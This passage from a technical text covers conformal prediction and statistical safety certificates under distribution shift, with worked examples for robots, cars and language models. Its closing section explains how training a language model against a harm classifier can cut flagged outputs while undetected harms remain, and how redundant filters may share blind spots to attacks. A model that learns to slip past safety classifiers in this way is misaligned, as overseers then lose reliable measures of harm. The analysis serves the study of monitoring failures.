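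The weighted guarantee is also marginal, so an unlucky calibration set can still give a margin that is too small. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) obtains a calibration-conditional guarantee by running the method at a stricter level. The paper also shows that relying on the largest ratio alone can waste much of the calibration data. In one example, the ratio is 21 for one group of inputs and about 0.99 for all others, yet a bound scaled by the largest ratio treats the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller.

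### Planning for every distribution in a set

A designer who doesn't know the ratios may still be willing to assume a limit on the size of the shift. A distributionally robust chance constraint requires the failure probability to be at most ε under every distribution in a chosen set, usually all those within some distance of the calibration distribution. Cantelli's margin enforces such a constraint for the set of all distributions with the given mean and variance.

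The choice of distance determines which shifts the set includes. Total variation allows a fraction t of runs to change in any way, so the designer calibrates for ε − t instead of ε. With ε = 5% and t = 1%, this raises the minimum number of calibration paths from 19 to 24. If t is as large as ε, no finite margin works, because the shift could make the errors arbitrarily large in a fraction ε of runs.

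The f-divergences measure how far the likelihood ratios are from 1. One of them, the chi-square divergence, is the average of (ratio − 1)² under the original distribution. If it is at most c, a failure probability of p can rise to at most

p + √(c × p(1 − p)).

If the chi-square divergence of operating conditions from calibration conditions is limited to 0.01, a 1% failure probability can still double to 2%, a 0.1% probability can rise to about 0.42%, and a probability of one in a million can rise to about 100 in a million. The chi-square and Kullback–Leibler divergences are both infinite if operation includes conditions that had zero probability in calibration, so a guarantee that assumes a finite limit on either divergence doesn't cover such conditions.

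Wasserstein distances measure how far the outcomes move. A bound on the ∞-Wasserstein distance limits how far any outcome moves, so if no position error grows by more than 1 cm, an extra centimetre of margin is enough to preserve the guarantee. A bound on the ordinary Wasserstein distance limits only the average movement, so the shift could be concentrated on the runs closest to failure. If the average is 1 mm, 1% of runs could move by 10 cm each, or 0.1% by a metre each.

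The table shows the margin the robot needs from the wall under each assumption, if its errors in calibration are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m.

| Largest shift allowed for | Margin for ε = 1% | Margin for ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 m | 0.31 m |
| Every error moves by at most 1 cm | 0.24 m | 0.32 m |
| Likelihood ratio of at most 2 | 0.26 m | 0.33 m |
| Chi-square divergence of at most 0.01 | 0.27 m | 0.38 m |
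| Total variation of 0.5% | 0.26 m | None is enough |
| Errors move by 1 mm on average | 0.37 m | 1.34 m |

In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) combine two of these sets, allowing a fraction t of runs to change arbitrarily and every other run to move by at most a distance r. They prove that the exact worst-case margin is the error that a fraction ε − t of calibration runs exceed, plus r. For a pedestrian forecast with ε = 5%, t = 1% and r = 0.1 m, the designer would take the error that 4% of calibration paths exceed and add 0.1 m. A further small correction accounts for the finite calibration set. Their guarantee is marginal, and *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) strengthens it to a calibration-conditional one.

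### Changes in the mix of groups

Sometimes the designer expects only the proportions of known groups to change. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), Giguere and colleagues adapted Seldonian algorithms to this case, which they call demographic shift. The user supplies the group proportions expected in operation, exactly or as intervals, and the safety test bounds the model's unfairness under those proportions.

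The same idea works for a chance constraint. Suppose a car completes 300 wet trips and 2,700 dry ones without a failure. With δ = 5% divided equally between the two groups, its failure probability is at most 1.22% on wet trips and 0.14% on dry ones. If the company knows only that between 10% and 40% of trips in operation will be wet, the overall bound is 0.57%, reached at 40%, and the car meets a 1% limit. The simpler likelihood-ratio bound is tighter in this example. The 3,000 trips together give a bound of 0.1%, and the largest ratio is 4, because wet trips could rise from 10% of the test to 40% of operation, so the bound in operation is 0.4%. The group bounds are more useful when failures are concentrated in a group that will become less common.

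*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) also gives guarantees that hold over a range of group proportions at once.

Behaviour within a group can change too. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that trains a diagnostic model on 2019 data. By 2023, the disease has become much more common in one demographic group. The paper proves that some fairness guarantees still hold after this kind of shift. If a model is equally likely to miss the disease in sick patients from each group, it remains so when the number of sick patients changes. Other fairness measures can change even if the model doesn't. The result depends on sick patients still resembling earlier ones, and a new variant of the disease could make them different.

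*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives bounds that don't depend on what caused the shift, but the user has to bound the shift within each group. In its example, an income-prediction model trained on data from a US state in 2014 could become less accurate and less fair on data from 2018.

### Adjusting the margin as errors arrive

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no limit on the shift. It raises the margin after each forecast error that exceeds it and lowers the margin slightly after each one that doesn't. In a simple version, the new margin is

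old margin + s × (miss − ε),

where miss is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and s is the step size. With ε = 5% and s = 0.1 m, each miss adds 9.5 cm and each success subtracts 0.5 cm, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

Adding up these changes over T forecasts shows that the final margin minus the first one equals s × (number of misses − εT). If forecast errors never exceed 2 m, the margin can't rise above about 2.1 m, because misses stop once it passes 2 m. The fraction of misses is therefore at most

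ε + 2.1/(sT),

or 7.1% after 1,000 forecasts and 5.2% after 10,000. This holds for any sequence of errors, even one that an adversary chose.

However, the bound doesn't limit the risk at any particular time. Suppose the margin is 0.8 m when fog arrives and forecast errors jump to 2 m. The car then misses 13 times in a row before its margin is large enough. In good conditions the method also keeps reducing the margin until misses return, so it treats 5% as a target miss rate rather than a limit. Rahaman and colleagues criticize earlier planners that use adaptive conformal prediction on these grounds, since their guarantees concern an average over time. A long-run average may be acceptable if a miss causes brief discomfort, but it is little help if the first miss can kill a pedestrian.

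### Generating calibration data for the current conditions

Rahaman and colleagues want a guarantee for each run without the very large margin needed to cover every possible condition. Their planner measures a nuisance parameter, an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, that summarises the current conditions. It then generates artificial calibration data for that value.

The generator is a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. Generating whole pedestrian paths would be slow, so the version in the experiments generates only forecast errors. Its inputs are the nuisance parameter, the current time, the time being forecast and the agent. The planner then computes one conformal threshold for the whole run from the generated errors in the usual way.

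The generated errors won't match the real ones exactly, so the planner adds a robust correction. This correction requires an upper limit r on the distance between the generated and real error distributions. With the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which the experiments use, the correction essentially adds r to the threshold. By the theorem, if r is large enough and the planner finds a feasible plan at every step, the probability of an unsafe run is at most ε.

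The researchers tested this in the ORCA simulator, where moving agents steer to avoid one another. A vehicle drives along a two-lane corridor while two obstacles come towards it, one in each lane. In ten test environments, the obstacles move slightly faster than in the original calibration data, and their destinations shift a little further sideways from one environment to the next. The nuisance parameter is the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The diffusion model learned from five of the ten environments. Four of the other five lie between training environments, so the experiment mostly tests interpolation.

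With ε = 10%, Rahaman and colleagues compared four planners:

- the standard conformal planner of Lindemann and colleagues, calibrated once on the original data;
- a planner with generated calibration data but no correction;
- a planner with generated data and a value of r estimated from test runs;
- a planner with generated data and a value of r calculated from the diffusion model's error on a small held-out set of data from the test conditions.

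When the vehicle planned only once, at the start, the standard planner often violated the safety limit. Using generated data without a correction also led to violations. Replanning reduced collisions, even when forecast errors exceeded their margins. Both planners with a correction kept coverage at the 90% target in all ten environments and were almost always safe. The paper gives the violation rates only in a chart, so the planners' safety ranking is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

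The comparison between the first two planners and the last two supports using the correction as well as the generated data. But it can't separate the effect of a well-chosen r from the effect of a larger margin, because no version added the same margin to the standard planner.

Computing time may also limit the method. Solving the planning problem took 42 milliseconds per step, and the total was less than half a second, including generating 500 to 1,000 samples. The researchers consider this fast enough because it is well below one second. But the simulation uses 125-millisecond time steps, so a real vehicle on the same schedule would have to replan within that time.

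### How large a shift should the designer allow for?

Every robust guarantee depends on its radius, the size of the largest shift it covers. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that no one can know the radius without prior knowledge. They suggest treating it as a tuning parameter or estimating it from data.

The first estimate of the radius compares generated errors with a few real runs from the new conditions. Without such runs, the planner uses data from the most similar conditions it has seen. Using that data is reasonable when conditions vary smoothly, but a few runs can't rule out a rare, large error. The ∞-Wasserstein distance depends on the farthest that any outcome moves, so a single unseen type of error can make the true radius much larger than the estimate.

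The second estimate uses a theorem about diffusion models that bounds the distance between real and generated errors by adding up the model's errors at each stage of turning noise into samples. The theorem bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the average squared movement, but the experiments apply the correction for the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Suppose the real error is 0.3 m larger than the generated one in one run out of nine and identical in the rest. The 2-Wasserstein distance is then at most √(0.3²/9) = 0.1 m, but adding 0.1 m to the margin may leave all of those runs outside it, and failures could rise from 10% to about 21%. The researchers also estimate a constant in the calculation as the largest value in a random sample, and they omit a term that vanishes only as the number of stages grows. The good simulator results are therefore evidence that this value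 of r worked in the simulator, but they don't show that the theorem justified it.

Engineering knowledge can sometimes put a limit on small shifts in the input. A manufacturer might guarantee that a sensor's reading is never off by more than 2 cm. If a safety score changes by at most k units for each unit of change in the input, an input shift of r changes the score by at most k × r. Aolaritei and colleagues use this step to reduce a shift in complicated data, such as images, to a shift in a single number. In their experiments with added image noise, the value of k that holds for every possible image was too large to be useful. They used k = 2 instead, without proof, and got the coverage they wanted in all the tests.

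Working with a single score also helps when a designer moves from a simulator to reality. If small details distinguish every real image from every simulated one, as they may, the total variation distance between the distributions of real and simulated images is 100%. The distance between the two distributions of forecast errors cannot be larger and may be much smaller. But the designer needs real runs to estimate that distance, and testing the policy directly in reality may take no more runs to show that the real failure probability is within a small limit.

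Aolaritei and colleagues also tested their method on wildlife-camera photographs, with test pictures from new locations. With the smallest values of the method's two radii that reached 90% coverage, the prediction sets contained about seven of the 182 animal classes. They found those values by trying a range of them on the test data, which a designer can't do before deployment, and they leave estimating the radii automatically to future work.

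Past changes can also indicate how large the next shift might be. Suppose a company has measured the shift each time it entered a new city. If the next city is exchangeable with 19 earlier ones, its shift has a 5% chance of being larger than all of theirs. This 5% chance that the guarantee doesn't apply is in addition to δ. The argument fails if the company started with the easiest cities, because the next city is then not exchangeable with them.

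A designer who can't justify any radius can at least report how much shift the certificate tolerates. A policy certified at 0.1% still meets a 1% limit if the total variation distance t is at most 0.9% or if no likelihood ratio is above 10. Anyone deploying the policy in a new environment can then judge whether the shift is likely to stay within either bound.

### Detecting a shift in operation

A monitor can check for shifts that the designer did not allow for. Conformal martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from conformal prediction, do this with the betting method used for test trials. After each run, the monitor ranks the new forecast error among all the errors so far. If the errors are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the earlier ranks were. The monitor starts with one dollar and bets that high ranks will occur more often than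 they would under exchangeability.

In one possible bet, a new error among the largest 5% multiplies the monitor's wealth by 4, and any other multiplies it by 0.842. Without a shift, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 ≈ 1, so the monitor neither gains nor loses on average. The probability that its wealth ever reaches 100 dollars is then at most 1%. If the alarm sounds at 100 dollars, the probability of a false alarm is therefore also at most 1%, however long the system runs.

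Detection takes time because the monitor has to collect evidence. Suppose a change in traffic makes 20% of errors as large as the largest 5% used to be. If the monitor has just started betting and has many earlier errors to compare with, its wealth typically grows by 15% per run and reaches 100 dollars after about 33 runs. If it has been betting for 100 ordinary runs before the change, it will usually have lost nearly all its wealth, and detection takes about 67 runs longer. Restarting the bets regularly avoids this extra delay but causes occasional false alarms. A shift that goes undetected for long also becomes harder to detect, because the new errors join the data the monitor uses for comparison.

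The delay is longer for rare events. If the monitor bets on failures, and their probability rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, an alarm takes about 280 runs even with the best bet for that change. About three of those runs will fail. Monitoring forecast errors can give an earlier warning because most large errors don't cause an accident, but it misses any change that makes failures more likely without affecting the forecasts.

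An alarm shows that the data have changed but doesn't measure how dangerous the system has become. The old margin no longer has a guarantee, and calibrating a new one takes at least 19 runs for a 5% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. Until then, the system needs a fallback, such as driving slowly, handing control to a person or stopping.

The designer has to show that the fallback is safe in both the old and new conditions, which is difficult if it relies on the same forecasts or sensors as the normal policy. A delivery robot may be able to wait on the pavement until fog clears, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop. The fallback must also be ready before any alarm, and it doesn't prevent failures between the change and the alarm. If pedestrians behave differently around a slow car, the pedestrian paths it records may not be suitable for recalibrating the normal policy.

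## What remains of the guarantee when a new policy changes the data?

Pedestrians react to cars, so when a car changes its plan, it also changes their paths, which it has to forecast. This is a policy-induced shift, a distribution shift that a system causes by changing its own policy. It makes calibration circular, because the car's margin determines its plan, the plan affects how pedestrians move, and their movement determines how large the margin should have been.

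Suppose pedestrians step aside when a car comes close, and the forecaster ignores this. If the car uses no margin, it passes so close that it would need a 1.2 m margin to cover 95% of their paths. With a 1.2 m margin, the car stays further away and pedestrians react less, so 0.6 m would be enough. But if the car then uses 0.6 m, it passes closer again and needs 0.9 m. Recording more paths with the 1.2 m margin would not have helped, because pedestrians react more when the car uses the smaller margin.

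### Enlarging the margin before each change of plan

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by limiting how much each change of plan can affect the pedestrians. Their method works as follows:

1. The designer starts with a margin large enough to be safe, and the car plans with it.
2. The car runs this plan many times without changing it and records the pedestrians' paths.
3. The designer computes the margin that the current plan needs, with a calibration-conditional guarantee.
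4. The designer bounds how far the next change of plan could move any pedestrian.
5. The designer adds this distance to the margin, the car makes a new plan, and the process returns to step 2.

The bound in step 4 uses a sensitivity β, the furthest a pedestrian's path can move per unit change in the plan. For a car that plans its speed, the change in the plan is the largest difference between the old and new speeds at any time step. If the data show that a radius of 0.8 m is enough for the current plan, β is 2 metres per m/s, and the new plan changes the speed by at most 0.1 m/s, the new margin is 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.0 m.

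This works because, under the new plan, the same pedestrian with the same intentions would walk a path never more than 0.2 m from the original, so a forecast error of at most 0.8 m becomes at most 1.0 m. If 0.8 m covers 95% of paths under the old plan, 1.0 m covers at least 95% under the new one. This is the same correction as for an external shift that moves every outcome by a limited distance, except that here the designer calculates the distance from the change of plan.

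The remaining difficulty is that the new plan depends on the new margin. The designer can try increasingly large margins, make a plan with each, and take the first margin that covers the effect of the resulting plan, but this requires solving the planning problem many times.

A faster version uses a limit on how much the margin affects the plan. Suppose each metre of margin changes the car's speed by at most 0.125 m/s. A metre of margin can then move a pedestrian by at most κ = 2 × 0.125 = 0.25 m. If the current margin is r and the data show that a smaller margin q is enough, the new margin is

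(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

With r = 1.8 m and q = 0.8 m, this gives a new margin of 1.0 m. Reducing the margin by 0.8 m changes the speed by at most 0.1 m/s, which moves pedestrians by at most 0.2 m, as in the example. If q is larger than r, the new margin is (q − κr)/(1 − κ). Both formulas require κ to be below 1.

The certification error δ applies to each round separately, so a designer who wants a guarantee for the whole process has to divide δ among the rounds.

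### How strongly do pedestrians react?

The method requires a finite, known β. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from Lipschitz assumptions, under which a small change in one quantity changes another by at most a constant times as much. They assume this of how the car's next state depends on its current state and commands, and of how the pedestrian's next state depends on the car and on the pedestrian's current state. Combining these constants over a whole run gives β.

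This β can grow exponentially with the length of the run. The paper's car simulation runs for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. Even if the car and pedestrian never come closer than 0.8 m, the formula gives a β of about 190. A speed change of 0.1 m/s would then add 19 m to the margin, which is farther than the simulated pedestrian could walk during the run.

The researchers acknowledge that the formula can be far too conservative. They suggest estimating β from data instead, by running plans with several margins and finding the largest change in the pedestrians' paths relative to the change in the plan. The probability that this estimate is too low then adds to δ.

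Real pedestrians may not have a useful β. A pedestrian may wait for a car approaching at one speed but cross in front of it if it is 0.1 m/s slower, which changes the pedestrian's path by several metres. An estimate of β from a few plans could easily miss such a jump.

The plan can also change abruptly, for example if a slightly larger margin sends the car round the other side of a pedestrian. The paper shows that the plan changes smoothly with the margin when the planning problem is convex and has a single well-behaved solution, but keeping a minimum distance from a person is not a convex constraint. The slower version avoids this assumption because it checks the actual plan for each margin, but it still needs β.

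### Results for a car and for quadcopters

In the car simulation, the pedestrian moves away from the car, but the forecaster ignores this reaction. The limit ε was 10%, δ was 5%, and each round used 1,000 runs. With both versions of the method, the margin fell to about 0.78 m and the cost of the car's plan also fell, while coverage stayed at the 90% target.

A version that recalibrated every round but without the correction had coverage close to zero in the early rounds, and coverage recovered only after the margin had settled. Two methods that calibrated just once used margins of about 0.54 m, and their coverage also fell to nearly zero.

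Coverage probably fell so far because the simulated pedestrian's random movements are small, so its paths under any one plan are nearly the same. A margin therefore covers almost all of them or almost none. Low coverage also doesn't necessarily mean many collisions, since this pedestrian leaves the forecast path by moving away from the car.

In the other simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. It started with a margin of 8 m, though 1.31 m would have been enough in its first runs. With κ = 0.6, the formula gave 3.82 m for the next round. By the fifth update the margin was 1.02 m, and the quadcopter's reward eventually rose from about 1.6 to 2.68.

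None of the methods in this test had a collision, including those that ignored the shift. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had themselves learned to avoid collisions. The test therefore gives no evidence that the correction prevents collisions, though it does show that the correction can allow efficient flight.

The theory also guarantees less than the quadcopter test needed. The researchers computed a 90% margin for each of the five other quadcopters and used the largest, so that safety would hold for all five together. But each could still leave this margin on up to 10% of runs, so Boole's inequality guarantees only that the probability of at least one leaving it is no more than 50%. In the simulation, measured coverage still stayed above 90%.

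The paper also proves conditions under which the margin settles at a fixed point, a margin exactly large enough for how pedestrians behave when the car uses it. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance from this point by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ is below one third. With κ = 0.25, the factor is two thirds. With the quadcopters' κ of 0.6, it is 3, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. When the margin is shrinking, the factor is only 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75 for the quadcopters, which may explain why their margin settled.

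The guarantee for each round requires a safe starting margin, a valid β and a feasible plan, but not convergence. It also assumes that the car follows a fixed sequence of commands during each run, but the quadcopter adjusted its commands as it flew.

### Recalibrating until the margin settles

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) study the same problem, which they call "endogenous distribution shift". Their method also recalibrates after each policy change, but it does not widen the margin to cover the next change, so its guarantee applies only at the fixed point.

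Repeated recalibration provably converges if the product of two Lipschitz constants is below 1. One limits how much the calibrated margin changes when the data shift, and the other limits how much the data shift when the margin changes. In the example of pedestrians who step aside, each change in the margin changes the required margin by half as much in the opposite direction. The successive margins of 1.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.75 m therefore approach 0.8 m. If the required margin changed by 1.5 times the change in the margin, the swings would grow each round.

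Binny and Dixit reduce such swings by averaging each new margin with the old one. If the car's margin moves only halfway to the new value, the factor of −1.5 becomes 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the margins converge.

Some margins can be too small before they settle, like the 0.6 m and 0.75 m in the example. In Binny and Dixit's simulation with two vehicles, the process starts without a margin, and 42.5% of those runs had a collision. Collisions occurred in none of the runs with the first calibrated margin, 6.5% with the second and 0.5% with the fourth. A designer would have to calibrate the margins in a simulator, and the results would depend on how realistically the simulated vehicles react.

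The table shows the final results. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurs.

| Method | Collisions, two vehicles | Success, two vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles | Success, three vehicles | Errors outside the margin, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43% | 57% | 35.2% | 24.5% | Not applicable |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
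| Recalibrated | 0.5% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Recalibrated, with a retrained forecaster | 1.5% | 97% | 0% | 97% | 7.1% |

A margin calibrated only once, ignoring how the new policy shifted the data, was too large in one setting and too small in the other. With two vehicles, only 0.3% of forecast errors fell outside the margin, although the limit was 15%, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles, all using margins, 40.4% fell outside it, although the limit was 10%.

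Recalibration without retraining also slightly exceeded the 10% limit. When Binny and Dixit ran recalibration for more rounds, the margins started changing again, which they interpret as an unstable fixed point. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that the margin has settled, even though the method uses it as its stopping criterion.

Binny and Dixit contrast their approach with work by Mei and colleagues (2025) on robots that navigate with learned perception. In that work, the shift arises because a safer planner takes the robot through different states from those in the calibration data. Binny and Dixit say that Mei and colleagues make the guarantee robust to this shift instead of adapting to it. But the guarantee covers only static surroundings, so it would not apply to a robot avoiding people, and it requires a particular type of sampling-based planner.

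### Conformal risk control

When a policy chooses its actions at random with known probabilities, as a language model does, the designer can calculate the likelihood ratio between the old policy and the new one. The designer then doesn't need to bound how strongly the environment reacts. Conformal policy control, Prinster and colleagues' method, uses this ratio to determine how far a system can move from a safe policy towards one optimised for performance.

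The method extends conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2024. Conformal risk control chooses a setting λ, where larger values are meant to be safer. Each of n calibration cases has a loss L(λ) between 0 and B. The designer picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra B is the worst possible loss, assumed for the new case. If the cases are exchangeable, the average loss on a new case is then at most ε.

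Conformal prediction is the special case where λ is the margin and the loss is 1 if a path leaves the margin and 0 otherwise. With 99 paths and ε = 5%, the condition allows at most four paths to leave the margin, so the margin is the 95th smallest error, as before.

The proof requires the loss to be monotonic, meaning that increasing λ never increases the loss for any individual case. If the designer knew the new case's loss and used it in place of B, the resulting λ would be no larger than the one actually chosen, and exchangeability would keep its average loss within ε. Since the loss is monotonic, the average loss at the λ actually chosen can't be higher.

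Some useful losses are not monotonic, so a stricter filter can increase them. Suppose a language model's answer to a medical question contains four claims, with confidence scores of 95%, 90%, 70% and 60%, and only the claim at 90% is false. Without a filter, a quarter of the claims are false. If the designer removes all claims below 80%, half of the remaining claims are false.

Prinster and colleagues extend the method to such losses by searching from the safest setting towards riskier ones and stopping before the first that breaks the condition. Every setting safer than the chosen one then also meets it. The average loss on a new case is at most

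ε + K × s,

where K is the most that the loss can change for each unit of change in λ, and s measures how much the chosen λ changes, on average, when one calibration case is replaced by another. If the designer knows K, using a stricter limit in the calculation can remove the excess.

The method was tested on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which GPT-4o had split into separate claims. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the loss stayed at or below every limit tested. The method also kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, and often many more. But Learn then Test can be expected to be more conservative, because it gives a stronger guarantee that holds with high probability over the calibration data.

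The theorem does not cover this result. The share of false claims jumps whenever the threshold removes a claim, so no finite K limits how fast the share can change.

### Mixing a safe policy with an optimised one

In conformal policy control, the setting changes the policy instead of the loss. The designer starts with a safe policy and an optimised one, and limits how much more often the new policy can take an action than the safe policy does. For each action, the new policy's probability is proportional to

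min(optimised probability, β × safe probability),

where β is now the limit on the likelihood ratio, not the sensitivity of pedestrians.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between a detour and a shortcut. Its safe policy takes them with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and its optimised policy with (0.2, 0.8). Capping each optimised probability at β = 2 times the safe one gives min(0.2, 1.8) = 0.2 for the detour and min(0.8, 0.2) = 0.2 for the shortcut. Rescaling these to add up to one gives (0.5, 0.5). If the shortcut fails 10% of the time and the detour never does, the failure probability is 1% for the safe policy, 8% for the optimised policy and 5% for the capped policy.

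| β | Detour | Shortcut | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 or less | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8 or more | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8% |

The new policy's risk can be more than β times the safe policy's risk. With β = 2, rescaling raises the shortcut's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, so the robot takes it five times as often as under the safe policy.

A language model has far too many possible responses to compute the rescaling directly, but it can still sample from the mixture. In the robot's case, the system draws an action from the optimised policy, which picks a shortcut with probability 0.8 and a detour with probability 0.2. The system always accepts a detour but accepts a shortcut only a quarter of the time, and it draws again after a rejection. It accepts detours and shortcuts equally often, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The same two policies can therefore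 serve users with different risk limits without retraining, although this sampling takes extra computation.

### Choosing the mixture from data

The designer doesn't know how often the shortcut fails and has to choose β from the safe policy's records. Suppose the robot has completed 1,000 trips with the safe policy. It took the shortcut on 100 of them and failed on ten. To estimate the risk of a policy that takes the shortcut with probability p, the designer gives each recorded shortcut a weight of p/0.1 and each detour a weight of (1 − p)/0.9. As in conformal risk control, the calculation includes one extra failure, here with the largest possible weight. The estimated risk is then

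110p/(1,000 + 10p).

The designer increases β from its lowest value and stops before the estimate exceeds ε. With a 5% limit, the search stops at β ≈ 1.68, where the robot takes the shortcut with probability 0.457. The true risk of this policy is about 4.6%.

The extra failure has a larger effect when the policy changes more. With no failures in the records, meeting a 1% limit takes 99 recorded trips for the safe policy itself and about 792 for the fully optimised policy, which gives each recorded shortcut a weight of 8.

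The guarantee is marginal, so it averages over the calibration data. If only five of the 100 recorded shortcuts had failed, the calculation would have accepted the fully optimised policy, whose real risk is 8%. Across the possible results of those 100 shortcuts, the chosen policy's average risk is 4.9%, but in 45% of cases its risk exceeds the 5% limit. The guarantee also averages over contexts, such as prompts or weather.

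### Learning and designing within a risk limit

Prinster and colleagues tested conformal policy control on problems where a system collects its own data. In active learning, a model chooses which examples to learn from next, usually those it is least certain about. The researchers marked some examples in three datasets as infeasible, mostly the unusual ones that such a model would choose. The datasets covered a robot arm, aircraft noise and healthcare use.

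The method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% limit while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without a limit. The paper suggests that avoiding infeasible examples made learning more efficient.

In the sequence-design experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed improvements to sequences of 32 symbols. Artificial test functions, meant to resemble the design of biological molecules, scored the sequences and marked some as infeasible. The model learned from its scores after each round. Without risk control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. With control, the researchers could adjust this rate by changing the risk limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no limit.

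The method also kept violations below a 40% limit in a test on a mathematical function with two inputs. A standard optimiser exceeded the limit at all three settings tested. Rewards were similar or slightly better with the risk control.

A failure in these experiments is mostly a wasted attempt, which helps explain why limiting failures could also improve performance. The experiments don't show how the method would perform with a failure limit of 1% or less, or where a failure injures someone.

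### What the guarantee requires

For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem limits the average loss to

ε + max(ε, 1 − ε) × s,

where s is the average relative change in β when one calibration observation is replaced by another. The proof needs the policy to change smoothly with β, and clipping the likelihood ratio ensures this. But clipping doesn't by itself make s small. If s is 1%, a 5% limit becomes 5.95%, while a 0.1% limit becomes about 1.1%. To support a small limit, s has to be much smaller than the limit itself.

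The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several rounds, the data come from several policies, each of which may depend on earlier data. Computing the exact weights then requires summing over every possible order of the observations, and 20 observations have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Prinster and colleagues therefore treat the past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. If the samples miss a rare action with a very large weight, the extra failure gets too little weight.

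The starting policy must already meet the limit. As in off-policy testing, it must also sometimes take every action that the new policy might take. The likelihood ratios also multiply over a long run. A car whose planner always makes the same plan in the same situation produces no data on other plans, so its designer would have to use a method like that of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues.

The guarantee holds only if contexts keep the same distribution and actions keep the same consequences. The method can account for pedestrians who step aside whenever a robot takes the shortcut, because the safe policy's records include their reaction. But if people learn over several weeks that the robot now uses the shortcut often, and change their behavior there, the old records no longer describe the risk.

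A Seldonian algorithm would test the delivery robot's optimised policy against the 5% limit. Because the policy's risk is 8%, the test would reject it with probability at least 1 − δ, and the robot would then keep its safe policy. Conformal policy control can instead make the rejected policy usable by having it take the shortcut less often, but it doesn't use a δ to bound the probability that the adjusted policy's risk exceeds 5%. A developer who wants both the adjusted policy and this bound could choose β with one part of the data and run a Seldonian test on the rest.

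## What can a valid certificate leave out?

Suppose the delivery robot's test trips were independent draws from its real operating conditions, and its failure probability is within the limit. The certificate is then correct, but people may still be seriously harmed. The failures may all affect one group or happen at the same time, or the test may have counted the wrong events.

### Who bears the risk, and when

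As with the car in fog, a limit on the failure rate across all runs can allow a much higher rate in one group. Under a limit of ε, a group that makes up a fraction q of the runs can fail at a rate of up to ε/q, so a group with a share smaller than ε has no protection. If 0.5% of a language model's prompts are in Welsh, the model could give a harmful answer to every one of them and still meet a 1% limit. People who write in Welsh would bear this risk on every prompt, whereas fog affects every driver only now and then.

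A small risk per task also adds up. A failure probability of one in 10,000 gives 100 expected failures in a million tasks. If the tasks fail independently, the total will almost always be between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that the only danger is a faulty software update, which has a one in 10,000 chance of happening and would make every task fail. The expected number of failures is still 100, but usually no tasks will fail, and very rarely all million will.

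The usual trial count doesn't distinguish between these cases. About 30,000 failure-free trials certify with 95% confidence (δ = 5%) that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000. But if all the trials used the same version of the software, they count as only one trial of the update.

Shared causes of failure also make backups less effective, as when separately written programs contain the same mistake. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the failure rates of redundant components, assuming they fail independently. By that calculation, if two filters each miss 1% of attacks, only 0.01% of attacks would get past both. But if one attack in 1,000 is of a kind neither filter can recognise, at least 0.1% will get past both.

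### Limits for each level of harm

A chance constraint with a single ε does not distinguish between a scraped wall and a death. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an alternative, the societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size. A designer can write such a curve as several chance constraints.

For the delivery robot, the limits might be 1% of trips for a damaged parcel, one trip in 10,000 for an injury and one in 10 million for a death. By the zero-failure rule with δ = 5%, certifying these limits takes 299, about 30,000 and about 30 million trips. Trials can therefore support the limits on mild harms, but evidence for the limits on severe harms usually has to come from elsewhere. For example, a top speed too low to kill anyone would be better evidence about deaths than any realistic number of trips.

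### Counting the wrong events

A certificate covers only the failures that the test records. This limitation matters most when the test relies on a learned model to detect failures, as HC-RLHF does with its cost model.

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of a language model's harmful responses and never flags a harmless one. At first, 5% of responses are harmful and the classifier flags 4%. The developer then trains the model until the classifier flags only 0.4%. If the training removed only the kinds of harm the classifier can detect, the 1% it missed remains, and 1.4% of responses are still harmful. A test on new prompts could correctly certify that the flagged rate is below 1%.

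The developer has to measure the classifier's catch rate again after training, by having people judge a sample of the responses it passed. Dividing 0.4% by the original catch rate of 80% gives 0.5%, which is far too low because the classifier now catches only two in seven harmful responses.

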